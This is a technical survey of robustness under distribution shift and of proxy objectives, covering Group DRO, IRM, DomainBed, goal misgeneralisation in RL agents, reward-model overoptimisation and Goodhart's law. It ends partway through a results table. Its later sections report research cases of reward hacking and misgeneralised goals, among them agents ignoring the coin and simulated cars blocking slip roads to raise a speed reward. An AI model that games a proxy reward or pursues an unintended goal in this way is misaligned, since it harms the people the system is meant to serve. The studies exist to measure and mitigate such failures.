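In a simple example, two numbers describe each picture. The first, shape, is positive for cows and negative for camels. The second, background, is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier's score is w × shape + v × background, and a positive score means "cow". Long training again leads to the max-margin separator, which here has the smallest w² + v² that gives a score of at least 1 for every cow and at most −1 for every camel in the training set. If every cow has shape 1 and every camel −1, the solution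 is w = 1 and v = 0, so the background has no effect even if 99 per cent of cows stand on grass.

Real animals vary, and a large group contains more hard cases than a small one. Suppose the least clear cow on grass has shape 0.5, while the least clear of the few cows on sand has shape 2, with camels as the mirror image. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a shape weight of w = 2, so w² + v² = 4, where v is the background weight. With w = 0.8 and v = 0.6, every example still scores at least 1 in the right direction, but w² + v² is only 1. The max-margin separator minimizes this sum, so it uses the background. If the cow with shape 0.5 then appears on sand, its score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier calls it a camel.

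Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to classify only the minority (animals on unusual backgrounds) by shape, divided by the length needed to classify all the animals by shape. For a background feature with values of 1 and −1, they prove that the separator's background weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. With r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers a score by at least 1.2, so an animal that scored 1 is misclassified. With r = 1, the weight is zero.

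The second reason, statistical skew, arises when training stops before it converges. In the earlier example, every cow has shape 1 and every camel −1. If 90 per cent of animals stand on their usual background, early gradient steps increase the weights on both shape and background. Under an exponential loss, the background weight soon settles at ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1, while the shape weight grows only as the logarithm of training time. The shape weight takes roughly 100,000 units of time to reach ten times the background weight, and roughly 6 billion to reach twenty times. The same slow growth of scores also makes the effect of importance weights fade in deep networks.

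To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one whose spurious feature matched the label and one whose spurious feature contradicted it. They duplicated the matching images until there were ten for every contradicting one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

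A spurious feature can be hard to notice. In another experiment, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and the rest had a green one, regardless of the animal. When every test photograph was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. They prove that linear classifiers on their simplest class of tasks don't rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent. They expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in other ways as well.

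### Protecting the worst group

If a developer knows which feature is spurious, she can divide the training data into groups by label and feature, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) then chooses the model f that minimises

max over groups g of L_g(f),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In the earlier two-group example, where everyone in A has y = 0 and everyone in B has y = 10, this means minimising the larger of c² and (10 − c)². The answer is c = 5, where both losses are 25. Unlike importance weighting, this calculation needs no estimate of the mix in use, because the loss is 25 for every mix. The cost of that protection is that if the mix stays at 90/10, c = 5 loses 25 where c = 1 would lose only 9.

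Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
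|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until every example fits | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so minimising the worst group's loss teaches it little more. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that Group DRO brings no benefit in this situation. Their conclusion fits their results on celebrity photographs, where worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent with or without Group DRO, but not the 17-point gain in the first row of the table.

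A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the model from fitting the training data perfectly, so it makes some mistakes. With ERM, these mistakes fall in the rare group. Under the strong penalty, ERM classified only 36 per cent of the worst group's training pictures correctly. Group DRO spreads the mistakes more evenly, and combining it with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs to 88.3 per cent.

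Small groups still have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds, with Group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not at test time, and its result depends on how the groups are chosen. If the groups in Colored MNIST are the two training sets, the colour rule has a worst-group error of 20 per cent and the shape rule 25 per cent, so Group DRO still favours colour. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule is always wrong in two of them, so Group DRO favours shape.

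### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) only needs the training data divided into environments, such as hospitals or years, so nobody has to name the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people often discard the record of which environment each example came from when they build data sets. The original NIST digits came from different groups of writers, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers.

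Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. In Colored MNIST, colour doesn't meet this requirement because a red digit's most likely label has a probability of 80 per cent in one training set and 90 per cent in the other. Shape does, since the most likely label for a given shape has a probability of 75 per cent in both.

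Checking the requirement exactly would mean retraining a classifier in every environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, instead multiplies the model's output f by a number w and measures whether changing w from 1 would help. It minimises the sum over environments e of

R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w f) at w = 1)²,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If f already has the best scale for an environment, the slope there is zero.

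If labels, shapes and colours are coded as 1 or −1 and the loss is squared error, the best prediction from colour alone is 0.6 × colour in the first training set and 0.8 × colour in the second. The compromise, 0.7 × colour, has slopes of 0.14 and −0.14 in the two sets. The best prediction from shape alone, 0.5 × shape, has a slope of zero in both. The losses over the two sets add up to 1.02 for the colour rule and 1.50 for the shape rule, so with the penalty included, the shape rule has the lower total only if λ is above about 12.

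The penalty can miss an unstable feature, because it tests only the overall scale of the output. Suppose that a stable feature matches the label 90 per cent of the time everywhere, while an unstable one matches it 80 and 90 per cent of the time in the two training environments. The output

0.625 × stable feature + 0.331 × unstable feature

has a slope of zero in every environment, however often the unstable feature matches the label. Its training losses are 0.30 and 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the best rule that uses only the stable feature, so no value of λ makes the stable rule win. If the unstable feature's match rate drops to 10 per cent, the mixed rule's loss rises to 0.76. (In this small example, the sign of the output still follows the stable feature, so accuracy does not fall.)

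*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 failed on variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape was not. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used a different coloured version of MNIST, with two colours for each label. IRM did no better than ERM with either of two definitions of the environments, while converting the images to greyscale worked perfectly. Deleting a spurious feature is safer than using IRM when a developer knows which feature is spurious and can delete it.

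### The comparison that changed opinion

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several populations to do well on an unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of them with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their software, DomainBed, included seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

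They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. A developer can use held-out images from the training domains, or leave out one training domain at a time and test on it. The third option uses labelled images from the hidden domain, which a real developer would not have. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, of ERM and four of the other methods:

| Method | Images from training domains | Left-out training domain | Images from hidden domain |
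|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL (matches means and covariances) | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than a point on average. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the collections. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7 per cent, compared with 84.5 for the best published result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed ERM's results to a larger network, more varied transformations of the training images and careful tuning. Some of the progress reported for special methods therefore came from comparing them with a weak version of ERM.

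Tuning can cancel a method's benefit, as it did on Colored MNIST. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8 per cent and ERM 52.0. A model that always learned whichever of the two rules was more accurate on its training domains would score 75 per cent on two of the hidden domains and 10 on the third, for a similar average of 53.3. With settings chosen on the hidden domain, IRM rose to 70.2 per cent and ERM only to 58.5. IRM could find the shape rule, but validation images that contained the same shortcut as the training images led to the wrong settings. On the other six collections, IRM averaged about 1.8 points less than ERM even when settings were chosen on the hidden domain.

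Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. They also questioned their own benchmarks, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons. Colored MNIST was the only one of the seven benchmarks built so that the relation between image and label changes from one domain to another, so ERM's strong results on the other six do not show that it would cope with such a change.

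### Do causes transfer better than correlates?

Much of the interest in invariance comes from causal reasoning. A cause should keep affecting an outcome in the same way when other conditions change, while a mere correlate may stop being informative. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks on tabular data from areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they compared models that used only the features that plausibly influence the outcome with models that used every available feature. In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate on both the original and new domains.

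An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how this can happen. A cause X₁ produces an outcome Y = X₁ + noise with variance 10, and the outcome produces an effect X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1, as a disease produces a symptom. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives an average squared error of 10. The best prediction from both X₁ and X₂ is (X₁ + 10X₂)/11, which has an error of 0.91.

Suppose the symptom becomes less reliable in a new population, so that the second noise has variance v. The combined rule's error becomes (10 + 100v)/121, which exceeds the causal rule's error of 10 only when v is above 12, twelve times its original value. At v = 100, the combined rule's error is about 83, and it grows without limit as v increases.

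Nastl and Hardt's result is evidence against using causal features by default for ordinary changes of place or population. It does not refute the theory, because the theory's guarantee is for the worst case. One objection to the result is that their domains may not have included a change severe enough for the causal rule to perform better. Another is that the researchers had to judge which features were causes, although they reported that their findings held when they allowed for mistakes in that judgement.

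### Replies from the invariance side

One reply is that earlier methods enforced the wrong kind of invariance. Many of them match representations between domains within each class to avoid the failures of overall matching described earlier. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) shows that this is not enough either. In the paper's counterexample, a stable quantity c determines the label, which is 1 when c is at least 0. The model's inputs are a reading x₁ = c + a and the offset x₂ = a, where a is fixed within each domain, as it might be for a particular scanner.

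The offset is 1 in the first training domain and 2 in the second, but c also differs between them. As a result, x₁ has the same distribution in both domains, evenly spread from 2 to 4 for label 1 and from −1 to 1 for label 0. x₁ therefore satisfies the matching requirement exactly, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training case correctly. In a test domain with no offset, cases with label 1 have x₁ between 0 and 2, so the model recognises only a quarter of them. Using the difference x₁ − x₂ would have given the right label in every domain, although it fails the matching requirement.

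Mahajan and colleagues propose matching inputs that come from the same object, such as two photographs of one person. On an artificial data set, their method reached 77.8 per cent accuracy in the new domain, compared with 57.6 for ERM and at most 64.7 for the other matching methods. But they gave the method pairs of inputs with the same value of the stable feature, which is close to specifying that feature in advance. For ordinary data, they offer an algorithm that estimates which inputs to pair.

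A more general reply came in February 2025, when Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, separated necessary conditions for success from sufficient ones. Two conditions are necessary:

- The model must be optimal in every training domain.
- Its representation must keep all the information about the stable features, though it may keep other information too.

The first condition is sufficient if any one of three others also holds: the representation contains only stable information, the training domains cover every combination of stable and spurious features, or the model is also optimal on copies of the data that vary everything except the stable features. With only three or four training domains, a developer cannot verify any of these. Special methods are designed to promote them anyway, but can violate a necessary condition. Matching representations does this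 when class frequencies differ, as explained earlier, and compressing a representation can discard a stable feature that was not needed in training.

The theory assumes that there is unlimited data from each training domain and that those domains together include every value of the stable features. Vuong and colleagues tested it on five of the DomainBed collections with a method that aligns representations only among inputs with similar predicted labels. The method averaged 64.6 per cent, compared with 63.3 for ERM and 62.6 for domain-adversarial training. Their table contradicts their claim that it beat all the other methods on every collection. On VLCS, which contains everyday photographs, it scored 76.4 per cent and IRM scored 78.5. On Office-Home, which contains images of office and household objects, it scored 66.4 and ERM scored 66.5.

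SWAD, a simpler technique that averages a network's parameters during training, gained more. It scored 66.9 per cent without any attempt at invariance, and adding IRM lowered the score to 65.4 per cent. Vuong and colleagues argue that averaging helps because it preserves more of the stable information. Their own method combined with SWAD reached 67.9 per cent. The evidence that compression does harm is clearer. On PACS, increasing the strength of the compression penalty from 1 to 100 cut accuracy on sketches from 82.6 to 44.1 per cent.

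The second of the three additional conditions, covering every combination, is also the best argument for working on broader data instead of a special loss. If a share s of the Colored MNIST training images came from the reversed population, in which colour matches the label only 10 per cent of the time, the colour rule's training accuracy would be 85 − 75s per cent. This falls below the shape rule's 75 per cent once s exceeds about 13 per cent, so plain ERM would then favour shape without environment labels or a penalty.

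Pretraining on a large, varied collection can work the same way if the collection includes cows on beaches as well as in fields. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that prior training on other data sometimes moved models off the usual line relating accuracy on P to accuracy on Q. But size alone is not enough, since a billion more pictures of cows on grass would leave the shortcut in place. If a developer can get examples that break the shortcut, collecting them is a better first step than any of the special methods.

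### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The same ambiguity affects agents trained by reinforcement learning when two goals earn the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent could still play the game, but it pursued a different goal from the intended one, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

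Success rates alone can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected randomly placed coins 59 per cent of the time, but most of these were coins that happened to be in its path, not coins it had learned to seek. A baseline agent collected 56 per cent, and the trained agent kept running right after missing a coin.

More varied training levels reduce the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was placed. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues cite an earlier result that moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough, and ask what happens when such levels are rarer.

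A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal ("go to the end") is also best for the true goal ("get the coin"). It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than an amount C short of the best possible return on the true goal, where return is total reward with later rewards counting for less. In a **proxy-distinguishing shift**, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The shift is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

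Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over the training levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment and fall more than βC short of the best true return. A policy that follows the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average training loss is at most α. With α = 0.005 and ε = 0.01, training could stop at such a policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

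### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising regret instead. A policy's regret in a level is the best return any policy could achieve there minus the policy's own return. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. If the policy ignores the coin, levels with a moved coin have high regret, so the adversary selects more of them.

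The second theorem guarantees that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a true return within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so in principle one policy can be optimal in every level, which makes the minimum worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on any mix of levels.

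The idea resembles Group DRO, but the adversary searches for bad cases, so nobody has to label groups in advance. The adversary looks for high regret instead of low return because every policy gets zero return on an impossible level, and an adversary looking for low return could keep choosing that level without teaching the agent anything. Regret on an impossible level is zero, so an adversary looking for high regret has no reason to choose it.

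Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. In the first, a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in the top left corner during training. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish during training. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but deployment levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

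Agents trained in the ordinary way on randomly generated levels pursued the wrong goal in the first and third games until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the second game, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The experiments compared two kinds of adversary. One, a form of prioritised level replay, stores high-regret levels and presents them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the corner game, every version of regret training succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact regret values, performed well in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

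Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return in each level. The researchers computed this with a maze-solving algorithm, but developers of more complex agents will rarely have an equivalent. A practical estimate uses the highest return seen so far in that level, which is too low if the agent has never played the level well. In the keys game, agents seldom reached a high return in distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimated regret for those levels was low and the adversary rarely selected them. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

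An adversary also cannot store a kind of level that never arises. With no distinguishing levels in training, regret training failed unless the edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The developer therefore needs a simulator broad enough to contain the cases that matter, even if she cannot say in advance which ones they are. She also needs a reward that is correct in those rare cases, because otherwise the adversary may concentrate training on the levels that teach the wrong goal.

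## Objectives that leave out part of what is wanted

Training on high-regret levels works only if the reward is correct in those levels. Often there is an objective gap, where the reward covers only part of what people want because the rest is hard to measure or nobody thought to include it. For example, a video site can count clicks much more easily than it can measure whether its users are better informed.

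Suppose that a person's utility, a number for how well things are going for her, is ln a + ln b. The quantities a and b draw on the same budget, so a + b can be at most 10. She starts with 2 of each and has a machine that increases a:

| a | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the machine uses the spare budget, and her utility doubles. The budget runs out at (8, 2), and from then on the machine can increase a only by taking from b. The proxy keeps rising, but she ends up worse off than when she started. The best allocation, (5, 5), would have given her a utility of 3.22.

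### When a missing term must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this decline is inevitable. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The person's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute. Raising any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The machine eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

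Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This does not always leave the person worse off than at the start. In the example, a floor of 1 for b would stop the machine at (9, 1), where her utility is still higher. She ends up worse off only if the floor is below about 0.42.

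The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. It concerns the set of possible states with a utility of at least u. The condition is that this set is compact for every u, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. If so, then for any proxy that omits an attribute, and for any level u, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that utility eventually falls to u or below. If the set is not compact for some u, the machine can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

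The example shows how the proof works. Among the possible states with a utility of at least 0, a is largest at about 9.90, where b is about 0.10. If b can go lower than that, the machine can increase a further, and every state with a higher a has a utility below 0. Compactness ensures that a largest value of a exists among the states with a utility of at least 0.

The result therefore depends on compactness and the low floor. Compactness fails if utility is a + b, because an equal gain in a can then offset any loss in b. Maximising a would keep utility at 10. The harm comes from diminishing returns, which make the last units of b worth far more than the extra units of a.

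Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. Optimizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, so utility falls to about 14.1. The loss stops there because, in this example, pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

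### Changing the proxy along the way

One remedy is to limit side effects by keeping every omitted attribute at its starting value. In the two-attribute example, the machine would stop at (8, 2), with a utility of 2.77. While the omitted attributes stay fixed, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in utility. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

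Another remedy is to update the proxy. This alone does not guarantee that utility rises, because a machine could destroy a large amount of b for a tiny gain in a before anyone intervened. An added assumption of efficiency rules this out, because the machine then lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy's gain requires. The person names the attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resource. At (8, 2), another unit of b is worth about four times as much as one of a, so she would switch the proxy to b, and the machine would move back towards (5, 5). Utility rises as long as she updates the proxy often enough to keep up with the machine.

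The two remedies work better together. If the proxy includes the most and least valuable attributes at each step and the machine holds the rest fixed, the process converges to the best possible state. These results also require utility to have diminishing or constant returns and the constraint to have a matching shape. The harder requirement in practice is that the person must know how much each attribute matters now, including attributes she left out because she could not measure them.

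### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers of language models usually learn the reward from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people prefer, and measuring how much its errors harm the policy's answers would take a huge number of further human judgements.

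Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of collecting human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called this the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure the gold score at any point.

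They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays the same, but it generates n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. To measure how far each method had moved from the original policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over the new answers of

ln(new probability of the answer / original probability).

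For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. Roughly, α is the initial benefit and β is the rate at which it wears off. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at around 1,400 samples and would take about 200 billion to fall to zero. Reinforcement learning can go past its peak more easily because it keeps moving the policy away from its starting point.

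Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. They also varied the other parts of the system:

- Larger reward models raised the peak score. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the model grew, while a single α fitted every size.
- More comparisons helped once there were about 2,000. Four passes through the same data did no better than one, while four times as much data did much better.
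- A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than one of 1.2 billion, but the two reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

A learned reward has a sampling gap because it comes from a finite number of choices, and more comparisons reduce that part of the error. This is consistent with the rule that more data of the same kind does not close an objective gap. More comparisons would not correct a mistake that the people making the choices share, such as preferring an answer that only looks right. The gold-model experiment excludes such mistakes by design.

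### What later experiments changed

The formulas have held up better than the numbers, which come from GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so a known bias towards long answers was not the whole cause.

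Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. For a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in quality is at most

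σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

M imposes a limit because the comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of 2pM normal draws is typically about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

The tests used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell which was right. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels had no noise. The evidence is therefore stronger for steeply diminishing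 returns than for the exact formula.

The theory also gives a rule for how far to optimise. The allowed KL divergence should grow with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the rule with human choices or with a policy that changes during training, since their experiments only select or reweight answers from a fixed policy.

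### When the goal falls and when it only stops rising

The goal can keep rising with a flawed proxy, though by less, if the proxy is the goal plus independent noise and both the goal and the noise are normally distributed. When the noise has three times the variance of the goal, the goal rises by an average of 1 for a rise of 4 in the proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error alone cannot explain their results, because their gold scores fell.

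In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the gain levels off but does not fall as the KL budget grows. Their lower bound uses a proxy equal to the expected quality of each answer given the comparisons, so maximising the proxy also maximises expected quality. The gain can fall only if the proxy overrates the answers chosen by maximising it.

Suppose that answer quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a reward model is exactly right except for one answer in 10,000, which it overrates. The errors are independent of quality. The table shows the average quality of the highest-reward answer among n. In the middle column, every error adds 10 to the reward. In the last column, every error adds at least 10, and the errors vary so much in size that the answer with the largest error always gets the highest reward.

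| n | Every error adds 10 | Errors of very different sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

With equal errors, quality dips and then recovers, because a large sample contains many overrated answers and the reward model still picks the best of them. With very unequal errors, the choice depends only on the size of the error, so quality returns to the average for an answer chosen at random.

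Quality can fall below its starting level only if high rewards are associated with bad answers. If the overrated answers were all nonsense with a quality of −5, the last entry would be about −2.5 in the middle column, where an excellent ordinary answer sometimes still wins, and −5 in the last column. A shared budget can have the same effect, as in the example of a and b, because raising the proxy then takes away from something else that matters. The strong form of Goodhart's law that Sohl-Dickstein described therefore requires both an imperfect measure and some reason why pushing the measure up damages the goal.

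### Stopping early, with a guarantee

Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the remedies for ordinary overfitting might also work against a flawed proxy. Early stopping is the simplest, but the developer can't use a validation score to decide when to stop, because it leaves out the same parts of the goal as the training score. The developer needs either some measurements of the goal itself or an assumption about how wrong the proxy can be.

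*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach. It treats rewards as directions and assumes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. At first, training can move almost straight in the direction of the proxy, which improves every reward within that angle. When training reaches the boundary of what is possible, it has to move along that boundary and turns away from the proxy. Once the angle between its movement and the proxy exceeds 90° − θ, at least one possible true reward starts to fall, so the developer stops training.

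In the example of a and b, the proxy's direction is straight along a. The machine moves in exactly that direction from (2, 2) to (8, 2), then slides along the budget line, at 45° to the proxy. A developer who allows for an error of more than 45° in the proxy's direction would stop at (8, 2) and avoid the whole decline. One who assumes an error of at most 30° would continue. That would be a mistake, because the guarantee holds only if the true error is within the assumed angle, and at (8, 2) the direction that improves utility fastest is 76° away from the proxy.

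The rule can also stop too early. Karwowski and colleagues explain that most of the candidate rewards would still be rising at the stopping point. If the true reward is one of those, stopping there achieves less of what the developer wanted than continuing would.

### Penalties for moving too far

For language models, the usual counterpart of a penalty on large parameters is to subtract from the reward a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the original model, which keeps the policy close to that model. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle closer to the original model, but the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

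Whether a KL penalty can keep a policy useful depends on how often the reward has large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the errors are light-tailed, meaning that their probability falls very quickly with size, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high utility. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward even with the penalty, while being no more useful than the original model.

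Suppose, for example, that the original model gives a particular answer once in a trillion attempts, and that the reward model mistakenly gives this answer a reward of a million. If the new policy gives the answer once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, even rarer answers have even larger rewards, so the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

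Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme rewards in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. The failure is therefore more a risk for other sources of reward than an explanation of what Gao and colleagues saw. Heavy-tailed quantities are common elsewhere, and a future reward might include one.

The chi-squared divergence penalises rare answers much more heavily. It is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of

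(new probability / original probability) − 1.

For the change just described, this is about a million. Its square root, 1,000, is as large as the gain in reward, so a penalty on the square root can cancel the gain, while a KL penalty would barely increase.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee from this penalty. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive in the situations that an existing base policy encounters. Reward hacking then means optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. Their theorem says that

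gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where each gain is relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. With the same proxy gain and χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

The divergence in this theorem compares how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action. Penalties for language models usually compare only the probabilities of actions in a given state. The two measures are the same for a single answer to a prompt, but not for a long series of decisions. For example, a pump that gives slightly too little insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in each action, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

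Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars earned a proxy reward for the average speed of all vehicles, while the true reward was shorter journeys. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block the slip roads, which let traffic on the motorway move freely and left everyone behind them stuck. These are the median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

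| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Language model | Small grid game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
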